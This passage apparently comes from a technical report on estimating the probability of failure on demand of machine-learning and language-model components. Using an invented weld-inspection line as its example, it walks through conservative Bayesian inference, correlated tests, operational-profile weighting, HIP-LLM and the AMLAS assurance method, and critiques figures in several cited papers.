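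They concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. They recommended designing plants that do not need such extreme reliability from software, and noted that British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed no claim below a PFD of 0.0001 for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, although it recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

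### Conservative Bayesian inference

A uniform prior is a poor description of ignorance. Applied to a probability of failure on demand (PFD), it implies a 99% probability that the system fails more than once in 100 demands on average, which few assessors would believe of software that has reached acceptance testing. Most assessors could not defend any other complete distribution either, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as 90% confidence that the PFD is at most 0.0001.

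*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses only those statements. It considers every prior that agrees with them and adopts the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind for self-driving cars. It applies equally to demands, under these conditions:

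- The PFD is constant and the demands are independent.
- The assessor has confidence θ that the PFD is at most ε, the goal that the developers aimed for.
- The assessor is certain that the PFD is not below some floor, which may be tiny.
- The PFD to be claimed, p, is larger than ε.

If the system then handles n demands without failure, the probability that its PFD is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

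The formula comes from a worst-case prior in which the PFD has only two possible values. If the system meets its goal, its PFD is exactly ε. If it misses the goal, its PFD is just above p, which is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from a good system's.

For the invented line, let the goal ε be 0.0001 and the claim p be 0.001. The classical rule requires 2,995 failure-free demands for 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the line meets the goal needs only 830, but one who is 50% confident needs 3,270, and one who is 10% confident needs 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred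 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

So the saving depends on θ. To justify a high θ, developers of conventional software sometimes argue that a program probably contains no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this argument to write the PFD as the probability that the software is faulty multiplied by the probability that faulty software fails. The argument doesn't work for a defect finder, which nobody expects to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the confidence from simple safety devices around the model, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. Without some such support, the θ that developers can justify is low, and the conservative method then requires more tests than the classical one. It also can't support a claim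 that the PFD is below ε, however long the test.

A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. In the earlier 90% case, if the assessor sets the floor at one in a million, one miss raises the requirement from 830 demands to 7,660. This happens because the worst-case prior changes with the evidence. After a miss, the least favourable assumption about a line that meets its goal is that its PFD is one in a million. A miss from such a line would be very unlikely, so the miss is strong evidence that the line does not meet its goal. If the floor were zero, no number of further successes would restore any confidence.

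In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how probable it is that the next m demands will all succeed, which a user is more likely to want to know. Their assessor divides the possible PFDs into intervals and gives only the probability of each interval. They prove what the worst case is given those probabilities and compare it with the uniform prior. An assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 successes and no failures to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for a PFD below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001, the worst case requires 46,861 successes, about ten times as many.

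With one failure the totals are 9,229 and 52,320, and with two they are 13,855 and 75,760. For some choices of interval, one failure permanently rules out the claim. Both calculations use the same software and test results, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior inside the intervals, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on what to do after a fault is repaired. It shows that keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more conservative than starting the count again from zero. This approach still assumes that the repair did no harm, which is a risky assumption after retraining.

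### Faulty judges and familiar test items

All these calculations assume that the oracle is right. Suppose that the inspectors who check the invented line notice only 80% of its misses, and that the ones they overlook are random. The line then appears to have a PFD of 0.8p, and the factory needs 3,744 demands instead of 2,995, which is a manageable increase. The problem is much worse if the inspectors overlook the same faint cracks as the defect finder. If those cracks make up 1 in 500 of the bad welds, the PFD is at least 0.002, but testing could show no failures in a million demands.

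Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If 1 in 1,000 of the welds labelled as bad is actually sound, even a perfect line will correctly pass about three of them in a test of 2,995, and these will be counted as misses. The line has only a 5% chance of finishing the test with no recorded misses. Supporting a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires labels that are considerably more accurate than that, or a second look at every apparent miss.

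Often no independent test, such as an X-ray, can show whether a language model's recommendation is right, so testers use another language model as the judge. Zhao notes that such judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own output. Comparing several judges doesn't expose a bias they all share, so someone has to check a sample of their verdicts on cases with known answers.

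Test items that the model saw in training cause a different error, often called contamination. A model may handle a familiar photograph correctly because it has memorised the answer. If 40% of the 2,995 test welds were in the training set and the model gets all of those right from memory, only 1,797 tests give evidence about new welds. The factory can then claim a PFD below about 1 in 600, not 1 in 1,000. For the defect finder, the factory can find the overlap by comparing its training and test records. It usually can't do this for a language model adapted from another company's base model, because it doesn't know what the base model was trained on. The simplest protection is to test on welds made after training ended.

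### Tests that are not independent

Ten photographs of one weld count as fewer than ten independent demands, because if the line misses the crack in one photograph, it will probably miss it in the others. In the worst case, 2,990 photographs of 299 bad welds are worth only 299 tests, which support a claim of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. Less obvious links between tests weaken the claim in a similar way. For example, welds photographed on one afternoon share the same low sun, and welds from one batch of steel share the same surface.

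Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, one failure does not make another more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p, so thousands of successes are no stronger evidence than one. The classical requirement for a PFD of 0.001 roughly doubles, to about 5,980 demands, when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.9, it rises to about 29,900, ten times the original number, because failures come in runs of ten on average and there are only a tenth as many runs for testing to encounter.

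The assessor doesn't know λ. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how confident they are in independence, then take the worst case as before. They conclude that simply assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failure, but so would an unreliable system with strongly correlated results if the test happened to begin in a period without failures. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. The paper also shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can lose confidence as successes accumulate, which makes the testing futile. In other cases, assuming independence is harmless,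 so an assessor has to work through the particular case to find out whether the assumption matters.

For the invented line, the practical remedy is to spread the sample over many days, shifts and batches, use one photograph per weld, and clear the language model's memory between welds.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Even when a model's output is random, the share of failures still estimates the PFD if the testers draw each demand at random and run the line once on it, with the settings that the factory will use. The model's randomness is just one more source of chance. The estimate becomes unreliable when testers use a small number of prompts (the texts given to a language model) and treat the answers as representative.

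*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests, with five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model answered each prompt three times in the shallow test and 100 times in the deep test. Both tests used a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers, and any answer that was not both safe and coherent counted as a failure.

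On the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. On the deep test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides large differences in reliability.

The number of repetitions cannot fully explain the gap between the shallow and deep scores. Averaging three answers per prompt instead of 100 makes the result noisier, but not systematically higher. In the shallow test, an answer that neither helps with a harmful request nor clearly refuses it earns half a point. Scored the same way, the deep results are about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, still well below the shallow scores. With 270 answers per model in the shallow test, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

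The failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were answers without a clear refusal, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. If only harmful answers count, the rates drop to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. If missing refusals also count but harmless gibberish does not, Gemma fails eleven times as often as GPT-OSS, compared with two and a half times under the broad definition. Broadwater checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but recommends further checks on the borderline between safe answers and missing refusals, which affects the rates most.

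Repetition is still useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three tries in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Increasing the randomness had little effect on three of the models, while GPT-OSS failed less often, about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 compared with 8% at 0.

Repeating the same prompts is no substitute for testing a wider variety. Each model's 9,000 answers came from the same 90 prompts, and Broadwater warns that error margins that assume independent answers may be too narrow. Even if a model had answered all 9,000 times without a failure, 90 independent prompts would support only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 3.3% of such requests. The invented factory would learn more about its PFD from one draft for each of 2,995 bad welds than from 100 drafts for each of 30.

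## Weighting test results by how the model will be used

A trained model's probability of failure on demand (PFD) changes with the mix of welds it inspects, so one factory's test result doesn't hold for another. If the testers recorded which kinds of weld the model missed, the second factory can weight those results by its own mix and may not have to repeat every test.

### One detector at two sites

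Suppose the defect finder in the invented weld line misses 0.5% of bad welds in clean images, 2.6% in poorly lit images and 20% under a coat of primer. Sites A and B install identical copies.

| Kind of bad weld | Missed | Share at site A | Adds to PFD at A | Share at site B | Adds to PFD at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Poorly lit | 2.6% | 25% | 0.65% | 30% | 0.78% |
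| Coated | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 30% | 6.00% |
| All | | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

At site B, the detector has less than a 3% chance of finding all of the next 50 bad welds, compared with about 36% at site A. The mix of bad welds can also change which model is the better choice. Another detector that missed 3% of every kind would be worse than this one at site A but better at site B.

The mix of images in a supplier's test can differ from the mix at both sites. A test with equal numbers of the three kinds would give a miss rate of 7.7%, almost four times the true rate at site A. A test with 95% clean images, 5% poorly lit ones and no coated welds would give 0.6%.

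### Reusing tests from a different mix

The precision of a weighted estimate depends on how many tests there were of each kind. Say the supplier tested 1,000 clean images with 5 misses, 500 poorly lit ones with 13, and 100 coated welds with 20. If w is the share of a kind at the site, p its miss rate and n its number of tests, the standard error of the PFD is

√ Σ w² p(1 − p) / n

Adding 1.645 standard errors gives approximate 95% upper confidence limits of 2.5% for site A and 9.0% for site B. At site B, 96% of the variance comes from the 100 coated welds. Another 900 coated welds with the same miss rate would lower the limit to 7.7%, while another 900 clean images would hardly change it.

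Testers can deliberately choose hard cases and still measure reliability, as long as they weight the results afterwards to correct for the difference between the test mix and real use. Zhao notes that, with this correction, testers can use one campaign both to look for faults and to support acceptance.

Weighting can't make up for a lack of tests on one kind of weld. If no coated welds were tested, their miss rate could be anything up to 100%, which could add as much as 5 percentage points to the overall miss rate at site A and 30 at site B. The categories also have to mean the same thing at both sites. If "coated" means thin primer at one and thick paint at the other, the 20% figure doesn't apply to both. Finer categories reduce this problem.

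### The Reliability Assessment Model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) took the division into categories much further in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their Reliability Assessment Model divides the whole space of possible inputs into small cells. It was the first reliability model for neural networks to combine the operational profile with evidence of *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the output. It applies to finished models, whatever their internal design.

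The quantity to estimate is λ, the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. If Oᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate within that cell, then

λ = Σ Oᵢ × λᵢ

Their main example comes from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

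1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** Each cell must be so small that every input in it has the same right answer. The smallest distance they found between points of different classes was 0.004013, so they chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 of them.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** They replace each recorded point with a small hump of probability and add up the humps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Oᵢ.
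3. **Estimate the error rate in each cell.** They draw random points inside the cell, run the model on them and count the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, the label is the right answer. If it contains none, the model's own most frequent answer counts as right. If it contains conflicting labels, they set the error rate to 1.
4. **Multiply and add.** Each cell contributes the product of its two estimates. If those estimates have variances V(Oᵢ) and V(λᵢ), the cell adds λᵢ²V(Oᵢ) + Oᵢ²V(λᵢ) + V(Oᵢ)V(λᵢ) to the variance of the total. For an upper limit at 97.5% confidence, they add 1.96 times the square root of the total variance.

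The comparison with the right answer in step 3 is essential because a model that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but wrong about every image of a cat.

For empty cells, however, the method treats the model's most frequent answer as the correct one. If a defect finder misses every crack in such a cell, its most frequent answer there is "no crack", and the method records no errors. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption, and that people may have to label the regions where a model does very badly.

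### What the experiments found

The method was applied to three sets of points and two well-known image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
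| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns show how weighting by the profile changes the estimate. The Siemens model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where many of the inputs also fall, so weighting raises the estimate. On MNIST, the most common cells are easier than average, so weighting cuts the estimate to about a third.

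The gap between the weighted estimate and the ordinary test error is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data are a random sample of real use, in which case the ordinary test error already estimates λ, with labels that don't come from the model. Yet for the sparse points, the weighted estimate is only about a tenth of the test error. Sparse data leave many cells empty, so many of the labels are the model's own answers, and an assessor should trust the test error instead.

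For the CIFAR10 images, by contrast, the estimate is nearly three times the test error, because the method also tests slightly altered copies of each image and the model gets many of them wrong. Those errors matter only if a user's camera produces similar alterations. The method assumes that every small alteration within a cell is equally likely, which is convenient but may not be true of any real camera.

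The published margins of error also need recalculating. For the Siemens points, the paper lists a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. With that variance, its formula gives an upper limit of about 0.0088. The printed limit is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

### Too many cells

A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in two would create so many cells that their count would have more than 900 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to compress each image to 16 numbers (8 for MNIST) and divided up that smaller space. Even then, they examined only the most common cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, processing these cells one after another takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

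For the unexamined cells, they suggest assuming either the average error rate of the examined cells or the worst case, an error rate of 1. The worst case is safe but limits how low the overall estimate can be. If the examined cells cover 99% of use, the estimate can't fall below 1%.

Choosing the cell size is also difficult, because the smallest distance between classes in the existing data is only an estimate, and new labelled data may reduce it. In the invented factory, if the engineers added a photograph of a harmless scratch that looks almost exactly like a hairline crack, they would have to use smaller cells and repeat the calculation.

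Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They pick recorded images at random, estimate the error rate in a small region around each, and average these rates, weighted by how common each region is in the profile. Their margin of error accounts for the random choice of regions, but they assume that the profile and the estimated rate for each region are almost exact. That assumption is hard to defend when the profile is the least certain part of the calculation.

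Weighting the recorded images by frequency also counts the common ones twice if the recordings already contain each kind of image in the same proportion as in use. Suppose 90% of the images in use are of one kind and 10% are of another, and the two kinds are spread over equally large regions. The rarer kind would then get only about 1% of the weight. If the rarer kind were the coated welds, the estimate would be far too optimistic.

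Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which trains the model on images altered to mislead it. On CIFAR10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated probability of misclassification. It had a similar effect on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. The vehicle's average precision, a common score for object detection, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, but its estimated reliability improved.

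For a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, however, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 (for one-way signs, from 0.99 to 0.52). Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Which model is better depends on how much the inputs vary in use. A factory with a fixed camera and steady lighting could easily be better off with the model that has the lower ordinary test error.

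Zhao has since put this point into the calculation itself. Let d be a demand, such as a weld with a particular crack, and let K(x | d) be the probability that it reaches the model as input x, one of its many possible photographs. With F(x) again marking the failures,

PFD = Σ P(d) × Σ K(x | d) × F(x)

where the first sum runs over the demands and the second over the possible inputs for each demand. K has to describe the variation that users really produce. A small difference in pixels does not guarantee that the right answer has stayed the same, or that anyone will ever meet the altered image. If testers draw photographs at random from the factory, those already include the natural variation, and adding a separate allowance for robustness would count it twice.

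### HIP-LLM, a version for language models

Language models need another kind of cell because pixel distances have no meaning for text. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025, uses types of task as its cells. It groups narrow *subdomains*, such as basic Python and data science, into broader *domains*, such as coding. Testers count the successes in each subdomain. The assessor then weights the subdomains within each domain, and the domains overall, by how often users will need them.

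The calculation is Bayesian. Each subdomain's success rate starts from a prior with two settings: the success rate expected in that domain, and how closely its subdomains should cluster around that rate. Subdomains in one domain share these settings, so results in one also affect the estimates for the others. The fewer tests a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from the rest of the domain. Results in one domain don't affect estimates in another, on the assumption that failures in coding are little guide to performance in, for example, legal work.

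Assessors give ranges instead of exact values for the prior, and the program repeats the calculation for many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results. The paper gives the example of a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A prior equivalent to having already seen α heads and β tails gives an estimate of (3 + α) / (10 + α + β) for the probability of heads. If α and β are both 2, the estimate is 0.36. If each can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not match its own formula. Giving ranges requires less of the assessor than choosing a single prior, but more than conservative Bayesian inference, because every prior in the set still has the same type of curve.

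If p is the weighted success rate, the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure is pⁿ, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about p.

The experiments used four models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026, and four public test sets. MBPP contains basic Python problems, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H contains reading tests for high-school pupils. The researchers had no real usage data, so they set the weights in proportion to the size of each test set. The last row below applies those weights to the published success rates.

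| Test set | Weight | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | 12% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ | 41% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H | 44% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted | 100% | 80% | 68% | 81% | 81% |

A model that succeeds on 81% of tasks has about a 12% chance of completing ten in a row. The mix of tasks also affects the success rate. When RACE-H's share of the two reading sets rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate on them falls from about 87% to 59%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls only from 89% to 85%.

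These results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models. In the paper's text, GPT-4o ranks second and all four models have a success rate of 80% to 87% on the next task, but in its table GPT-4o ranks last, at 68%. GPT-4o's 55% for RACE-H causes this contradiction, and the model's sensitivity to the mix also depends on that figure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated a system with a known success rate of 0.586. With the correct weights and between 100 and 1,000 tests per subdomain, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. HIP-LLM was no more accurate than a much simpler Bayesian model, which gave 0.578, but its range showed how much the estimate depended on the prior. When the weights were based on the size of the test sets, the range was 0.571 to 0.575, which is further from the true rate and half as wide. Because the range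 reflects only uncertainty about the prior, it doesn't show whether the weights are wrong.

A repeat of the simulation used ten times as many tests, but its printed results can't be right. With the correct weights, the central estimates (0.578 to 0.580) lie below the 90% interval (0.583 to 0.602) that should contain them.

HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. A task can be a whole conversation, but nothing may carry over to the next task. This rules out agents with memory and tasks that build on earlier ones. If the language model in the invented line remembered earlier welds, one wrong recommendation could lead to more, and pⁿ would no longer describe its chance of an error-free run.

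Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did test one form of memory by asking 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. They then raised the assumed success rate from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945 and found that the final estimates shifted smoothly. But raising the success rate does not show what happens when failures are linked, so the test provides little evidence about agents. The researchers warn against applying the method to agents.

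### Where an operational profile can come from

Logs are the obvious source of data for estimating a profile. Zhao and colleagues point out that these records don't need labels, which makes them much easier to obtain than test data. They also warn against using training data for this purpose, because developers usually balance the categories in it so that the model learns all of them.

Unlabelled logs can, however, give a misleading PFD. The invented factory's camera records every weld, but the PFD depends on the mix of *bad* welds. Suppose 70% of all welds at site A give clean images, 25% are poorly lit and 5% are coated. If 1 in 50 coated welds is bad, compared with 1 in 200 of the others, coated welds make up 17% of the bad ones. The PFD is then 4.3%, more than twice the 2.0% calculated from the camera log. The factory needs X-ray results or repair records to find the mix of bad welds.

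The categories must also be recognisable in the log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts HIP-LLM to a system that extracts official hazard statements for chemicals. It divides the chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. Nobody can sort new requests this way without already knowing the answer, so the paper suggests a stand-in such as the size of the molecule. Sorting is easier in the invented factory, where staff can measure the brightness of a photograph and look up whether a weld has been primed.

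Zhao mentions other gaps in language model logs: important groups of tasks may be rare, privacy rules limit what companies can keep, and only some users leave feedback. Published statistics on how people use a popular chatbot can inform a first guess, but they describe millions of people rather than one repair shop.

A pilot can fill some of these gaps. The factory could run the detector alongside its inspectors without acting on the output, and X-ray the welds to see which were bad. This would produce a profile and test results from the same welds. At 1,000 welds a day, of which 1 in 200 is bad, it would take 40 days to collect 200 bad welds. About ten of those would be coated if site A has the mix assumed in the first table. That is too few to measure the miss rate on coated welds well, so the factory should test extra coated welds and weight the results.

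A new site has no logs and may have no time for a pilot. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with records from similar products, having experts adjust them, and adding simulated data if necessary. Engineers who can't say exactly what share of bad welds will be coated may still be willing to give a range, such as 2% to 10%. They can then check that range against data from the first months of operation.

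### Stating a bound when the profile is uncertain

Tunctürk and colleagues use a simple formula to turn a log into a range for each share. If m of the M logged demands belong to a category, the estimated share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2 and 10 coated welds among 200 bad ones, the share is between 5.0% and 5.9%. With 1 among 20, it is between 4.5% and 13.6%.

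These ranges show only how much the best estimate depends on the prior. They leave out sampling error, which is much larger here. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen bad welds are coated, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2.4% to 9%. A safety case should use this wider interval.

Once the assessor has a range for each share, they can find the worst case by making the share of the worst category as large as possible, then the next worst, while keeping each share within its range and the total at 100%. For example, if site A expects 60% to 80% clean images, 15% to 35% poorly lit ones and 2% to 10% images of coated welds, the worst case is 10% coated, 30% poorly lit and 60% clean, which gives a PFD of 3.1%. The most favourable mix gives 1.3%.

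The miss rates are uncertain too. With the supplier's 1,600 tests, the 95% upper limit for the worst mix is 3.9%, compared with 2.5% if site A knew its mix exactly. The site could therefore claim a PFD below 4% for any mix within the stated ranges. If the ranges are only 95% certain, confidence in the whole claim is lower, and the assessor has to allow for that. The claim also covers only the mix expected at acceptance, not later changes.

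Whether limited test evidence or uncertainty about the profile matters more depends on the system. Tunctürk and colleagues at first fixed the share of chemicals with a single hazard statement at 20%. Letting it vary from 5% to 35% increased the width of the range for their system's failure probability from 0.026 to 0.038, so limited test evidence accounted for more of the width than the profile did. At site A the profile matters more, because the detector is much worse on coated welds than on the rest.

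Some inputs, such as welds in a new alloy, may not fit any category. A cautious assessor can reserve a share of expected inputs for them and assume that the model fails on all of them. Reserving 1% adds almost one percentage point to the PFD, so the assessor could not claim a PFD below 1 in 100.

When the bound is too high, the factory can also narrow the conditions of use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a study of a vehicle's classifier, restricts its claims to a fixed part of the vehicle's operation with a stable operational profile. Site B could do the same by sending every coated weld to a human inspector. The detector's PFD on the remaining bad welds would then be 1.4% instead of 7.0%, without retraining. Any bad welds the inspectors missed would still affect the safety of the vessels.

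## Accepting a model that someone else trained

Site B could reuse the supplier's test results only because the supplier had recorded which kinds of weld the detector missed. Many buyers get only a file of weights, some installation instructions and one accuracy figure. Most guidance on writing safety cases for trained models is meant for people who work alongside the developers, so a buyer has to work out which parts they can still follow.

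### AMLAS after training has ended

The University of York's method is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have since applied it to a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alarm and software that recommends doses for sepsis patients.

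AMLAS runs in parallel with development, and the team can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem late. For example, if a detector fails in fog, the developers can collect foggy images and retrain it. But the buyer of a finished model can only accept it, restrict its use or reject it.

| Stage | Main records | What the buyer can do after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Description of the system and its surroundings, safety requirements for the model | All of it |
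| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | All of it, but only to judge the model |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, training and test data, log of how the developers made them | Reconstruct the training part from the supplier's records, create new verification data |
| 4. Learning | Log of design decisions, developers' internal test results | Reconstruct from the supplier's log, or drop the claim and test more |
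| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | All of it, given enough access to the model |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and inputs, integration tests, monitoring plan | All of it |

### The stages still open to the buyer

Scoping means working out what the whole system needs from the model. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They base three requirements on how many signs a careful human driver would miss, how fast the car goes and how quickly it can brake. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

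A supplier can't do this for the buyer, because the answer depends on the system around the model. The car can tolerate misses in 5% of frames because its camera films each sign many times. The invented weld line takes only one photograph per weld, so a detector that just met the car's requirement would give the line a PFD of 5%.

The requirements stage turns these needs into measurable quantities for the model. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues set one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness. Mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and position errors in one score, so a detector can meet the target and still miss too many signs. For example, a detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, scores 0.90. It meets the target but fails the requirement to find signs in 95%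 of frames.

Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the target satisfies the original requirements, and the 2021 guidance warns against relying on a single measure. A buyer should insist on separate counts. Adelard makes a related point about *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of real defects found). A supplier that advertises 97% precision for a weld detector has not said how many bad welds the detector misses.

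The buyer may even be better placed than the developer to verify the model. AMLAS requires test data that had no influence on training, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the published safety case for the pedestrian braking system, also emphasises this rule. Developers have to keep such data away from the colleagues who train the model, but a factory that photographs its own welds after the detector is delivered knows that those images were not used to train it.

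AMLAS calls for verification data that include many difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light, so the buyer still needs a separate random or weighted sample to estimate the PFD. AMLAS also suggests mathematical proofs of robustness, although these don't yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses.

How much of this a customer can do depends on their access to the model. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, some developers let customers download a model's weights, while others only let them send inputs to the model over a network. Customers of a hosted model can test it, but they can't prove anything about its weights or check for themselves that the weights stayed the same during the test.

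At deployment, the buyer checks that the model still works on the equipment that will run it. Paterson and colleagues describe a small in-car computer that needs a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight less precisely. The compressed copy may perform worse, so they repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware. If the invented factory runs its detector on a small computer inside the camera, the supplier's tests on a large server may have covered a slightly different model.

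A team may also have to return to the scoping stage after deployment. When hospitals began using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis, its safety team discovered that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

### What only the supplier knows

AMLAS sets requirements for four properties of the data. The data should match the place of use (relevance), cover the conditions that occur there (completeness), carry correct labels (accuracy) and contain enough examples of each kind (balance). Nobody can collect the training data again after the model has been trained, so a buyer depends on the supplier's records to check these properties.

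The records are useful even to a buyer who plans to test thoroughly, because they show which cases need extra testing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A hospital that knew this would test the model on many more women. Similarly, a factory would test extra coated welds if it learned that its detector's training set had almost none.

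Anyone accepting a model should ask separately how its data were labelled. In an eye-disease study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. If a weld supplier's inspectors labelled photographs by eye, the detector may have learned to miss the same faint cracks that the inspectors missed.

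Assessing the learning stage depends on the developers' log of which type of model they chose, how they trained it and why. Training involves chance, so developers usually produce many candidate models and choose among them using internal test data. Choosing this way makes the selected model's internal score overstate its reliability. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true miss rate of 2%, and each is tested on 1,000 bad welds. If their misses are unrelated, the best candidate will typically miss only about 11, an apparent miss rate of 1.1%. A buyer should ask how many candidates there were, and should not use the internal score to estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

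A buyer can still make part of the case for a model without the data and learning records. In the argument that Hawkins and colleagues lay out, the verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and the records add confidence in those results. The buyer can drop the claims about how the developers worked, state openly that those claims are missing, and test more. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who starts with less confidence in a model needs more failure-free tests.

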